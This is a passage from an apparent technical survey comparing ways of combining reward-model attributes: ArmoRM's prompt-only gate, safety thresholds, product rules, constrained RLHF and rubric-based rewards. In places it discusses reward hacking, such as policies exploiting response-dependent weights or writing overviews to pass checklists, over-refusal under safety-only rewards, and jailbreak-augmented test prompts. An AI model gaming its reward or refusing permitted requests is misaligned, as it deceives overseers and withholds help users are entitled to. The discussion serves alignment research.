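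The source of the safety score makes this more likely. The safety ratings came from BeaverTails, whose research group also produced PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, one of the datasets used to train the gate. The safety score is probably most accurate on prompts like the ones in that dataset, so raising its weight there would improve the gate's predictions even if the prompts were no riskier than others. The score may be less reliable on an unfamiliar kind of dangerous request, and training the gate only to predict labels could then lower the weight where a developer would want it to be high.

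PKU-SafeRLHF-30K is also small. Judging by its name, it supplies about 30,000 of the roughly one million training pairs, or about 30 of the 1,024 pairs in an average training step. HH-RLHF adds many more comparisons about harmful requests but mixes them with comparisons about ordinary helpfulness. To reduce its loss on HH-RLHF, the gate has to distinguish between prompts within that dataset, which is some reason to expect it to learn more than which dataset a prompt came from.

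The synonyms example fits the hypothesis but doesn't support it strongly. Code complexity could get a high weight because that score happens to predict the labels on HelpSteer prompts, but the weight could equally be a random result of overlap between attributes.

### Published checks on gate weights

There appears to be no published test of whether ArmoRM, QRM, MiCRo or a later model of this kind gives safety more weight on risky prompts than on harmless ones. The table lists what the papers and ArmoRM's model card do report.

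| Model | What is known about its gate weights | Are the weighted scores named? |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | The three largest effective coefficients for one harmless prompt | Yes |
| QRM | No gate weights reported | Yes |
| MiCRo | A heatmap of weights for several prompts | No |
| Model of Yifan Wang and colleagues | Agreement and removal tests for each head | No |

Accuracy results don't show whether the gate gives safety more weight on risky prompts. ArmoRM's gate improved its Safety score on RewardBench by 2 points over fixed weights, but a higher safety weight is only one possible cause. For example, the gate might have moved weight between truthfulness and instruction following.

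Shen and colleagues' heatmap shows that MiCRo's gate weights its heads differently for different prompts from the RPR dataset. It can't show whether those weights are sensible, because the heads have no names and it isn't obvious which one should get the weight on a prompt about safety.

Shen and colleagues warn that a head could encode harmful preferences, since nobody supervises what each head learns. They recommend testing the heads on safety datasets such as PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF, and masking any head that gives unusually high scores to rejected responses. They also suggest having people inspect the responses each head scores highly.

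This check would catch a bad head but miss a bad gate. Suppose one head reliably prefers safe responses, another prefers detailed ones, and neither is harmful enough to mask. If the gate puts a weight of 0.9 on the detail head when someone asks for help with a crime, the model may rank the compliant answer first. An audit therefore has to examine the weights and scores together.

The heads can be named afterwards, but only approximately. Yifan Wang and colleagues gave a language model the ten validation pairs on which a head made its largest contributions and asked it to describe the pattern. They tested the descriptions on new examples by comparing the size of the head's contribution with a language model's judgement of whether each example fitted. The rank correlation was 0.42 on Reddit data and 0.36 on the larger dataset. Descriptions based on gate weights from the model they adapted reached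 0.34 and 0.26. Even the better descriptions leave most of a head's behaviour unexplained, so a weight on a head described as "prefers safe answers" would still be uncertain evidence about safety.

ArmoRM and QRM avoid this problem because each score has a name and a known source of ratings, so they are the easiest of the four models to audit for safety.

### Contributions inside the backbone

The *reward-lens* study examines the parts of ArmoRM's backbone that produce the hidden state. It divides the backbone into 64 components, two for each of its 32 layers, and measures each component's linear contribution and causal effect. The linear contribution is how much the component's output adds to the reward when the final hidden state is written as a sum. The causal effect is how much the reward changes when the component's output for the chosen response is replaced with its output for the rejected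 one.

In ArmoRM, components that seemed to add a lot to the reward were no more likely to have a large causal effect. The rank correlation between the two measures was −0.28 on a helpfulness pair, +0.13 on a correctness pair and +0.08 on a safety pair, with an average of −0.03. One reason given in the study is that later layers can make up for a change in one component, while an early component may add little directly but affect everything after it.

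Each correlation comes from a single preference pair, so a larger sample might give different figures. The calculation also replaces the gate with a plain average of the attributes, which gives verbosity a coefficient of +0.053, whereas the actual coefficient in the model card's example is −0.109. The study attributes some of ArmoRM's irregular behaviour, such as large differences between pairs in how early the preference forms, to its prompt-dependent gate, but a calculation that leaves out the gate can't establish this.

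The result also doesn't apply to the attribute scores. After ArmoRM has computed them, it only multiplies them by their weights and adds them up, so no later layer can compensate for a missing term. An attribute's contribution at this last step is therefore the same as its causal effect. For example, removing the safety score changes the difference between two rewards by exactly the safety weight times the corrected safety gap.

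### How to test the safety weight

Testing ArmoRM's priorities would require little more than the released model, which outputs the gate weights and the raw scores separately. The test would use pairs of prompts that differ in risk but in little else. For example, one prompt might ask how to open a locked car after losing the key, and the other how to open a locked car that belongs to a neighbour. If the difference in safety weight within each pair had a standard deviation of 0.10, 200 pairs would give a standard error of 0.007 for the average difference, so an average increase of 0.03 on the risky prompts would be easy to detect.

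The testers could write each request in several styles, such as a chat message and a programming task, to tell whether a gate is responding to risk or recognizing the dataset a prompt resembles. The table shows invented safety weights for two gates.

| | Risky, chat | Harmless, chat | Risky, programming | Harmless, programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate that follows risk | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
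| Gate that follows style | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Both gates have the same values for risky chat messages (0.30) and harmless programming tasks (0.09), so comparing only these two prompt types would not distinguish the gates. They differ in the other two columns.

The next step is to multiply the weights by the spread of the gaps, using several responses to each prompt. The spread needs a separate line in the results, because safety scores should vary more on risky prompts whatever the gate does. These figures are again invented:

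| | Risky prompts | Harmless prompts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety weight | 0.30 | 0.10 | 3 |
| Standard deviation of safety gaps | 0.40 | 0.05 | 8 |
| Weight × standard deviation | 0.12 | 0.005 | 24 |

Safety has 24 times as much influence on the risky prompts, but the gate accounts for only a factor of 3. The remaining factor of 8 comes from the safety score itself and would also appear in a model with fixed weights. An audit that reported only the last row would attribute both factors to the gate.

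The testers would then remove the safety term and measure preference accuracy again. RewardBench's Safety category suits this because it covers both dangerous and harmless requests. If the safety weight works as the developers intended, accuracy should fall clearly on the dangerous requests and stay about the same on the harmless ones, or rise there if the safety score tends to favour needless refusals.

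If accuracy hardly falls on the dangerous requests, other attributes may carry the same information as the safety score. Retraining the gate without that score would show whether they can replace it completely. The testers could also repeat the normal training with different starting values, since training a gate takes only minutes. If the safety weight varied widely between runs while accuracy stayed the same, no single run's weights would reliably show the model's priorities.

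Swapping weights between matched prompts would test the gate most directly. A tester could rank two responses to the request about the neighbour's car using the weights from the question about the lost key. The attribute scores stay the same, so any change in the ranking comes from the gate. If instructions for breaking into the car rank first only after the swap, the original weights were keeping that answer from winning. If swaps across hundreds of prompts change almost no rankings, the gate's response to risk has little practical effect, however much the weights differ.

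### Setting the priority by rule

Developers can write a priority on safety for dangerous prompts directly into the reward. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) does this for models that reason before they answer. A reward model gives each response separate scores for safety, utility and honesty, based on both its reasoning and its final answer. The reward puts safety first on harmful prompts. On harmless prompts, it considers all three scores and uses a minimum, so a very safe but useless response can't get a high reward.

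An invented example shows why the minimum matters. Suppose a needless refusal scores 0.95 for safety, 0.10 for utility and 0.90 for honesty, while a helpful answer scores 0.80, 0.70 and 0.80. The helpful answer leads by only 0.12 on the average score (0.77 to 0.65), but by 0.60 on the lowest score (0.70 to 0.10). A gate that takes only the prompt as input can't reproduce the minimum in general, because which score is lowest depends on the response.

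A rule like this makes explicit which attribute comes first on a harmful prompt, whereas ArmoRM's priorities have to be inferred from experiments. But the rule depends on sorting prompts into harmful and harmless beforehand. A misclassified prompt is scored entirely by the wrong reward, while a gate can give an ambiguous prompt an intermediate weighting.

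## What does a gate that reads only the prompt miss?

ArmoRM's gate can also assign the wrong weights to a prompt, and nothing in the response can then correct them. There are good reasons for this design, though.

### The case for leaving the response out

A gate that reads only the prompt gives both responses in a preference pair the same non-negative weights, so a response with higher corrected scores on every attribute always ranks first. MJ-VIDEO's gates also read the video, so this guarantee no longer holds. Two videos with identical scores can get different rewards solely because the gates weight those scores differently. Suppose both videos score 0.8 on alignment and 0.4 on safety. If the weights are 0.9 and 0.1 for one video and 0.1 and 0.9 for the other, their rewards are 0.76 and 0.44.

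A gate that takes in the response also gives a language model in training a way to raise its reward without improving its response. Suppose a response scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, its reward is 0.41. If adding a few lines of code moved the weights to 0.8 and 0.2, the reward would rise to 0.76, although the response would be no safer. With ArmoRM's gate, changing the response can change the scores but not the weights.

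Haoxiang Wang and colleagues also count the gate's small computational overhead as an advantage. This is a weaker argument, because the backbone computes the hidden state at the end of the response anyway, so a gate could use that state with just as little extra computation.

A compromise is to use the response only to decide which criteria apply. In *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025), Llama 3 70B rated responses against many safety rules. Its yes-or-no ratings were unstable when a rule was unrelated to the conversation, such as a rule on animal protection in a conversation about cybercrime. Adding a third option, "Irrelevant", solved this. Some AI judges go further and weigh the criteria after reading both responses.

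### Harmful answers to harmless prompts

Suppose someone asks how to clean a stained sink. One answer is safe, and the other is slightly more thorough but recommends mixing two products that together give off a toxic gas. The gate reads only the question, which looks harmless, so it gives helpfulness a weight of 0.95 and safety a weight of 0.05. If the dangerous answer scores 0 on safety instead of 1, it loses 0.05. If it also scores 0.06 higher on helpfulness, it gains 0.057 and ranks first by 0.007.

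A safety weight of 0.05 is realistic for ArmoRM, because equal weights on its 19 attributes would each be about 0.05. In a model with only two attributes, helpfulness and safety, and a safety weight of w, the dangerous answer ranks first if its lead on helpfulness is more than w / (1 − w) times its deficit on safety. Raising w from 0.05 to 0.2 would increase the required lead from 0.053 to 0.25 times the deficit.

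The other attribute scores provide some protection, because they do depend on the response. A helpfulness or correctness score, if accurate, should be low for advice that could poison the user. The protection is weaker when the user would welcome content that harms someone else.

Chatbots sometimes give unsafe answers to harmless prompts. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. Some of the unsafe responses were to prompts that the team's classifier had labelled benign.

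### Risky requests in innocent wording

The same paper describes two requests to OpenAI's o3 for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material. The model, which learned to refuse requests that looked harmful, answered fully when the request resembled an engineering problem and refused when the wording was more suspicious. o3 is a chatbot, not a gate, but a gate that reads only the prompt could make the same mistake by giving safety a high weight for one wording and a low weight for the other.

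Better classification can't fully solve this, because many requests have both legitimate and harmful uses. Yuan and colleagues give examples from biology and cybersecurity, where a general answer may be safe but a detailed one may be dangerous. The prompt alone doesn't determine which kind of answer the model will give.

*reWordBench* (2025) tests reward models on RewardBench inputs rewritten in ways that preserve their meaning or the correct ranking. According to *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), one of reWordBench's 28 rewrites puts a known jailbreak, a text meant to get round a chatbot's safety training, in front of a safety-related prompt to test whether the reward model then prefers the harmful response. With ArmoRM, a tester could also record the gate's weights. If the safety weight fell sharply when the jailbreak was added, the gate would be a likely cause of any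 error. If the weight held steady and the ranking still changed, the error would come from the attribute scores.

Haoxiang Wang and colleagues worked only with English data and caution that performance may differ in other languages. There appears to be no published test of whether a gate trained this way gives similar safety weights to a risky prompt and its translation.

Explicit labels can teach a model to recognise many risky prompts. In *AUDITPLAN*, Jampani, Mishra and Ekbal (2026) used labelled examples to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model to classify prompts as benign, jailbreaks or attempts to extract hidden information. It classified about 93% of test prompts correctly. The training and test attacks used similar techniques, so accuracy could be lower on unfamiliar ones. ArmoRM's gate was trained without labels of this kind.

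### Why a weighted sum is a poor veto

A developer could respond to all this by giving safety a high weight on every prompt. But the softmax weights sum to one, so the other attributes would then count for less. Suppose safety has a weight of 0.9 and helpfulness 0.1, and the model compares two refusals of a dangerous request:

| | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 0.10 | 0.97 | 0.883 |
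| Refusal with safe alternatives | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.878 |

Both responses are safe, and the second is much more useful. The first, a bare refusal, still ranks higher because of a 0.05 difference in safety scores, which could easily be a prediction error. Dropping the requirement that the weights sum to one wouldn't help, since the ranking depends only on the ratio of the weights.

A high safety weight acts as a veto only if the scores have limits. If all scores lie between 0 and 1, a safety weight above 0.5 ensures that a fall in safety from 1 to 0 outweighs any gain in helpfulness. For a fall of 0.5, the weight must be above two thirds, and for a fall of 0.1, above 0.91. ArmoRM's scores come from a linear layer, which doesn't confine them to that range, so no weight below 1 guarantees that a fall in safety will outweigh a gain in helpfulness.

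### Llama 2's threshold

Meta used a rule that depends on both the prompt and the response. *Llama 2* (2023), the report on Meta's chat models of that name, describes two separate reward models, one for safety and one for helpfulness. The reward is:

- the safety score, if the developers had tagged the prompt as likely to draw out unsafe responses, or if the safety score is below 0.15
- the helpfulness score, in all other cases

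The second condition for using the safety score, a score below 0.15, catches the dangerous cleaning advice. Nobody would tag the question about the sink, but the dangerous answer has a safety score of 0, so its reward is 0 however helpful it is. Before reinforcement learning, Meta applied a logit function to the scores and rescaled them, which keeps their order.

Meta reports a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.55 for the threshold on its safety test set. For every 100 unsafe responses, the threshold catches 55, misses 45, and wrongly flags about 7 safe ones. On an untagged prompt, a missed response is scored on helpfulness alone. Raising the threshold would catch more unsafe responses but also flag more safe ones.

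The reward also jumps at the threshold. On an untagged prompt, a response with a helpfulness score of 0.90 gets 0.90 if its safety score is 0.16, but only 0.14 if its safety score is 0.14. A small prediction error can therefore change the reward greatly. For unhelpful responses, falling below the threshold can raise the reward. A response that scores 0.05 for helpfulness and 0.16 for safety gets 0.05, while one that scores 0.04 and 0.14 gets 0.14. The second response gets the higher reward despite being worse on both scores, which can't happen with ArmoRM's weights.

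On tagged prompts, helpfulness doesn't count. A bare refusal and a refusal with useful alternatives get the same reward if their safety scores are equal. If someone tags a harmless question by mistake, a helpful answer to it gets no credit for being helpful.

### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

For GPT-5, OpenAI's reward on safety-related prompts was the product of two scores, each between 0 and 1:

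reward = helpfulness × safety

A response with a safety score of 0 gets no reward, and the reward doesn't jump at any threshold. The table compares the rules on four possible answers to the sink question. The Llama 2 column shows the reward before rescaling.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Gate weights (0.95, 0.05) | Llama 2's rule | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe advice | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.715 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
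| Dangerous advice | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.722 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dangerous advice that the safety model underrates as a risk | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.770 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Needless refusal | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.098 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Only the product ranks the safe advice first. It also keeps the main advantage of a prompt-only gate, since a response that scores higher on both helpfulness and safety always gets a higher reward. But the importance of safety varies with the response. A fall of 0.1 in the safety score lowers the reward by 0.09 if helpfulness is 0.9, but by only 0.01 if helpfulness is 0.1.

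However, multiplying helpfulness by safety rules out an unsafe response only if its safety score is 0. A response that scores 1.0 for helpfulness and 0.8 for safety gets 0.80, more than a fully safe response with a helpfulness score of 0.75. A mistaken safety score of 0 also removes all reward from a good answer.

Yuan and colleagues compared this training with refusal training in two otherwise similar models. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, human reviewers rated 90% of responses safe with the new method and 87% with refusal training. They found the new method's response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and refusal training's in 30%. The new method also used different example answers and called for partial help where full help would be unsafe, so we can't attribute the whole gain to the product. OpenAI's helpfulness score counts explaining a refusal and suggesting alternatives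 as helpful. This probably matters a good deal, because every refusal would otherwise score close to zero.

### The problem of over-refusal

A strong safety reward with nothing to balance it can teach a model to refuse too much. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which describes a safety classifier for Alibaba's Qwen models, includes an experiment with a reward based only on that classifier. The trained model became almost perfectly safe by refusing an extremely high share of requests. A second reward that also penalised refusals avoided this over-refusal and still raised a separate safety measure from about 60 to over 97.

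Another approach is to reward compliance only on prompts that look sensitive but deserve an answer. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) gives a safe response to a harmful prompt 1.5 points. On a sensitive prompt, it gives 0.5 for safety and 1.0 for compliance, so a safe answer that complies gets 1.5 and a needless refusal gets 0.5. But as the rule is written, an unsafe answer that complies gets 1.0, twice as much as the refusal. Because the two rewards are added, compliance can make up for a lack of safety, which a veto on unsafe answers would prevent.

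The same reward also has a veto that sets it to zero if the model invents the result of a tool call. A safe refusal that includes an invented result then scores no better than an unsafe answer to the same harmful prompt, so training doesn't favor the refusal for being safe. Each extra veto creates more cases like this.

### Rewards that count only when the answer is right

Developers can also make a reward conditional on correctness. Suppose half the reward is for a correct answer and half for secondary qualities such as formatting. With a weighted sum, a wrong answer with perfect formatting gets 0.5, the same as a correct answer with terrible formatting. If the secondary reward counts only when the answer is correct, the wrong answer gets 0 and the correct one still gets 0.5.

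Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, recommends this step after a model learns to exploit a reward with several parts. The book mentions one reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. With this step, a model that almost never answers correctly gets almost no reward to learn from, so Verma suggests partial credit for that stage. Many chat prompts also have no correct answer to check.

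Jampani and colleagues apply the idea to safety. Their model first writes a short hidden plan, which labels the threat and commits to answering, refusing or deflecting. It then writes its response. The main reward depends on both:

| Plan | Response | Main reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Safe | +2.0 |
| Correct | Unsafe | −2.0 |
| Wrong | Safe | −0.5 |
| Wrong | Unsafe | 0 |
| Badly formatted | Either | 0 |

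A model that refuses everything will often be safe, but it misses the +2.0 on harmless prompts because its plan is wrong. Jampani and colleagues compared this reward with a weighted sum of the same five component scores, using a model with 3 billion parameters. Successful jailbreaks fell from 24.0% to 11.6%, and refusals of harmless prompts also fell, from 11.0% to 2.0%, so the gain in safety didn't come from refusing more.

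The table looks odd where the plan is wrong, because an unsafe response gets 0 and a safe one gets −0.5. The total reward also includes the five component scores, which must favour the safe response by more than 0.5 to reverse the order. The method also needs someone to give every prompt a correct threat label, but only during training.

### Limits on harm instead of weights

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, set a limit on harm rather than choosing a weight for safety. They trained a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm, whose score is positive for harmful responses and negative for harmless ones. They originally aimed to maximise helpfulness while keeping the cost of every response at or below zero. That is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead.

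Training then maximises the average of helpfulness − λ × cost. The multiplier λ rises when the average cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. The weighting therefore changes over time, but at any moment it is the same for every prompt.

Dai and colleagues compared the method with seven fixed values of λ, from 0.01 to 100. The extreme values improved results on one goal at the expense of the other. Values of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as the adjustable multiplier, according to GPT-4's judgements. Over three rounds of training, harmful responses on the team's test prompts fell from 53% to 2.5%. The team also collected new difficult prompts between rounds, which probably contributed to the drop.

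A limit on average cost lets very safe responses offset unsafe ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, two responses have costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, which meets the limit even though the second response is unsafe. They instead count negative costs as zero, which raises the average to 2.5, above the limit.

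In this formula, a response just over the limit loses only a little reward, so the reward doesn't jump as it does in Llama 2's rule. The training procedure is more abrupt because it divides each batch into safe and unsafe responses, then trains on helpfulness alone for the safe ones and on both goals for the unsafe ones.

Peng and colleagues tested both methods on a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters. GPT-4 judged 22% of the model's responses safe at the start, 46% after Safe RLHF and 69% after the new method. The cost model gave higher figures for the two methods, 77% and 91%, but training had optimised against that model, so GPT-4's figures are probably more reliable. Although the new method penalises every unsafe response, GPT-4 judged nearly a third of responses unsafe after it.

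*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF doesn't formally guarantee that the trained model will meet even its average limit, and proposes a method with a probabilistic guarantee. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) balances reward against cost during text generation, without changing the language model. An average limit applies to a language model's responses as a whole and can't rank two responses to the same prompt, so a developer who wants to filter data or rank candidate answers still needs a rule for combining the reward and cost scores.

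## How does a learned gate compare with criteria written out for each prompt?

A gate can only reweight attributes that its developers chose in advance, such as the 19 in ArmoRM. If someone asks for a wedding toast that doesn't refer to the groom's first marriage, ArmoRM has no score for that requirement, although its instruction-following scores may partly reflect it. A language model can instead write the requirement as a criterion, add others that suit the prompt, and judge each response by the whole list, which researchers often call a rubric.

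### From prompt to criteria to score

DeepSeek-GRM, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, writes its criteria and its judgement in one piece of text. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, built the main version on Gemma 2, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters. It works in three steps:

1. The model reads the prompt and one or more responses, then writes a list of criteria, which the paper calls principles. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, describe it as writing out weights for them too.
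2. It writes a critique of each response based on those criteria.
3. It gives each response a whole-number score from 1 to 10, which a program extracts from the text.

The program extracts only the final scores, so nothing forces them to equal a weighted sum of anything in the critique.

Whole-number scores often tie, and a single run may rest on poor criteria, so the model can judge the same responses several times and add up the scores, with random variation in the text and the responses in a different order. If response A gets 7, 6 and 8 in three runs and response B gets 7, 7 and 5, A wins by 21 to 19, despite tying the first run and losing the second. A second 27-billion-parameter model, the meta reward model, can also rate the runs so that only the better half count.

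Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-GRM without labels for the right criteria, just as a gate is trained without labels for the right weights. They first fine-tuned the model on judgements that had ranked the best response highest. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 when the best response got the highest score and −1 when it didn't.

Writing criteria first seems to help the trained model, whose average over four benchmarks fell from 69.9 to 67.5 without that step. On RewardBench's Chat Hard category, untrained Gemma's score rose from 59.1 to 64.0 when it wrote its own criteria, but GPT-4o's fell slightly, from 76.1 to 75.9.

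### Rubrics as training rewards

Developers can also prepare the criteria for each prompt once and reuse them for every response to it during training. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI models used a reference answer to write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific prompt. Each criterion got a label, which the team converted into a weight: 1.0 for "Essential", 0.7 for "Important", 0.3 for "Optional" and 0.9 for "Pitfall" (avoiding a common error). A response's reward is the total weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

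Under this weighting, a response that fails an essential criterion can outscore one that meets it. If a rubric has one essential criterion, weighted 1.0, and two important ones, weighted 0.7 each, the weights total 2.4. A response that meets only the essential criterion scores 1.0 / 2.4 = 0.42, while one that meets only the two important ones scores 1.4 / 2.4 = 0.58.

Gunjal and colleagues got their best overall results when they dropped the formula, showed the judge the whole rubric, including its labels, and asked for one rating from 1 to 10. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on these ratings scored 35.9% on 1,000 medical prompts from HealthBench. Training on ratings made with neither a rubric nor a reference answer gave 23.9%, and training on ratings based on a reference answer gave 31.7%, so the reference answers probably explain much of the gain. HealthBench also grades responses with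 rubrics, which may favour a model trained on them.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) directly compares checklists with ArmoRM. A 72-billion-parameter model wrote a checklist of yes-or-no questions for each prompt, with an importance weight from 0 to 100 for each question. The same model then scored every response on every question, and the response with the higher weighted average in each pair was labelled as chosen. The table shows how a 7-billion-parameter chatbot performed on two instruction-following tests after training on pairs labelled in different ways.

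| Source of the labels | IFEval, average | InFoBench, overall |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 77.3 | 78.1 |
| ArmoRM | 76.0 | 83.5 |
| Same 72B judge, no checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 |
| Checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 |

The judge did 3.4 and 8.0 points better with the checklist than without it. This is good evidence for writing out the criteria, although small programs also checked some requirements exactly. ArmoRM almost matched the checklist on InFoBench with a model about a ninth of the size, but it did worse on IFEval, which tests format and other exact constraints.

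In early experiments, some chatbots met their checklists by writing an overview of a response instead of the response itself. The team then added the same requirement to each prompt's checklist, at the maximum weight of 100: the response must address the request directly and suit its context.

### Do the weights matter once the criteria suit the prompt?

The cleanest test changes only the weights and keeps the criteria and the judge's verdicts the same. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on six benchmarks of preference pairs. Like ArmoRM's gate, the paper's method gives non-negative weights that sum to one and don't depend on the responses. A language model compares the criteria two at a time and picks the more important one for the prompt. The chosen criterion should get α times the weight of the other, where the developers set α. The final weights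 fit these ratios as closely as possible. If the picks contradict one another too much, the model repeats the comparisons.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for the capital of France. One answer is correct, and the other is wrong but has a heading and a friendly closing. If correctness, the heading and the closing have equal weights, the wrong answer scores 2/3 and the correct one 1/3. Suppose the model picks correctness over each of the other two criteria and rates those two as equal. These comparisons determine which criterion matters more, but the developers still decide by how much when they set α. With α at 2, the weights are 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, and the answers tie. With α at 3, the weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the correct answer wins.

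The next table gives preference accuracy in per cent. In the "direct" column, a language model assigned all the weights at once. *Focal Reward* (2026) includes an example of such a prompt, which gives GPT-4o the question and its criteria and requires non-negative weights that sum to one.

| Benchmark | Equal weights | Direct weights | Weights from comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 77.1 | 77.8 | 79.5 |
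| ResearchQA | 58.3 | 58.9 | 61.2 |
| JudgeBench | 76.2 | 77.0 | 78.3 |
| RM-Bench, Chat | 74.0 | 73.1 | 76.9 |
| RewardBench, Chat Hard | 80.5 | 80.2 | 81.8 |
| RewardBench 2, precise instruction following | 72.0 | 72.3 | 76.2 |
| Average | 73.0 | 73.2 | 75.7 |

Asking for weights directly added only 0.2 points on average, while the comparisons added 2.6. Another method in the same study ignored importance and gave less weight to criteria that overlap, which added 1.7 points. Much of the harm from equal weights may therefore come from counting the same quality several times.

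Yang and colleagues chose α separately for each benchmark, which could inflate their results, but the method still beat its strongest competitor on average at every α of 2 or more that they tried. The gain also depends on the judge. When Gemini 3.5 Flash checked the criteria, the gain fell from 2.9 points to 0.3 on RM-Bench but rose from 1.3 to 4.2 on Chat Hard.

Other comparisons found less benefit from varying the weights. *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training software agents to act safely, compared weights that the judge wrote for each task with one fixed set for all tasks. The fixed set gave safety scores 0.1 to 3.0 points higher on the three models tested, and usefulness differed by at most a point, so the developers adopted the fixed set. In *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026), separate weights for mandatory rules and recommended principles were only marginally better than equal ones. *MetaRubric*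 (2026) revises both the wording and the weights of its criteria during training, and freezing both lowered the score on a hard version of HealthBench by 3.17 points. This result doesn't separate the effect of the weights from that of the wording.

Weights probably matter less here than in ArmoRM because choosing the criteria is already a kind of weighting. A rubric for an algebra problem can leave out safety, which has the same effect as a weight of zero. ArmoRM computes the same 19 scores for every prompt, so only its gate can make an irrelevant score count for less. The choice of criteria can matter as much as the weights. In *Auto-Rubric* (2025), picking a varied set instead of a random one improved results on RewardBench 2 by 3.16%.

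### Equal weights don't give equal influence

A rubric's weights can mislead in the same way as a gate's. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied judges that give each criterion a continuous score based on how much more likely they are to answer "yes" than "no". If meeting one criterion raises its score by 20 on average and meeting another raises its score by 5, then with equal weights the first has four times the influence, merely because the judge is more confident about it.

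One remedy, rescaling the scores so that every criterion has the same average effect, can make rankings less accurate. When Fan and colleagues tried it with the true labels, the share of response groups that one judge ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. Dividing by a small average effect also magnifies the random errors in that criterion's scores.

They then compared equal weights, the benchmark's official importance weights, and weights from a small network similar to a gate. The network takes in the judge's scores and the type of each criterion, so its weights can depend on the responses. It beat equal weights in nine of ten settings, by 0.4 to 5.2 points. The official weights lowered accuracy in four settings and left it unchanged in two.

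The correct ranking in this test depends only on how many criteria a response meets, so all criteria matter equally and a network can improve the ranking only by compensating for the judge's uneven scores and errors. The result therefore doesn't show that importance weights are useless. ArmoRM's gate may be compensating in a similar way when it puts a large weight on an unexpected attribute.

### Should the weights depend on the responses too?

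Zongqi Wang and colleagues think that every comparison has its own relevant dimensions and weights, and that nobody can infer either without seeing the prompt and both responses. They consider lists of criteria fixed in advance suitable for tasks with clear rules, such as checking citations, but too narrow for role-play or open-ended conversation.

A gate that reads only the prompt doesn't need to know whether two answers differ on a dimension already on its list. If they are equally polite, for example, the weight on politeness has no effect on their ranking. The argument for reading the responses is much stronger for concerns that first appear in a response. Few people would put "doesn't recommend mixing products that give off a toxic gas" in a rubric for cleaning a sink, but a judge that has read the dangerous answer can add it.

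Writing criteria after reading the responses can also let the standard shift from one comparison to the next. This can produce the same kind of cycle as MiCRo's mixed probabilities, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Zongqi Wang and colleagues trained models that compare two responses at a time, and had to run tournaments between responses to turn the results into rewards for reinforcement learning. Rubrics fixed beforehand, like those of Gunjal and colleagues, avoid the problem by applying the same criteria to every response.

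### Can a person read and correct the priorities?

A doctor can read a rubric for a medical question, notice that it omits a drug interaction, and add a line. Nobody could extend ArmoRM this way, because a new concern would need its own ratings and score. A developer can overwrite ArmoRM's gate weights, for example by setting a minimum for safety, but it's hard to know what to correct when code complexity gets the largest weight on a request for synonyms.

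A judge's written reasons can be easy to read and still be wrong. Zongqi Wang and colleagues give an example with two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. The judge rates both as factually correct and ranks the first higher for its structure. The human reviewer also prefers the first, but because the second contains historical errors. The judge's verdict is right, but its explanation would mislead readers about the second answer's accuracy.

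To see how common this is, the team used a language model to compare critiques by several models with human critiques of the same responses. Among correct verdicts, the critique was flawed in 26% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter judge. The comparing model was right on 39 to 46 of 49 hand-labelled critiques, depending on the method. A critique could also count as flawed for giving a valid reason that the human reviewer didn't mention.

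Even a sound critique doesn't prove that its reasons produced the score. One way to check would be to change "accuracy matters most" to "tone matters most" in the criteria and see whether the scores change as expected. With a gate, the weights determine the reward by construction, although it may be unclear what each attribute score measures. Written criteria can have this advantage too. Gunjal and colleagues combine the judge's verdicts on readable criteria using a weighted formula that anyone can check, though each verdict remains as hard to explain as an attribute score.

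### Cost and consistency

ArmoRM needs one pass of an 8-billion-parameter model per response and generates no text. DeepSeek-GRM writes criteria and critiques with a model more than three times as large, and its best results take 32 runs plus the meta reward model. The checklist method averages 25 scores per item, so a ten-item checklist takes 250 scores from a 72-billion-parameter model for each response.

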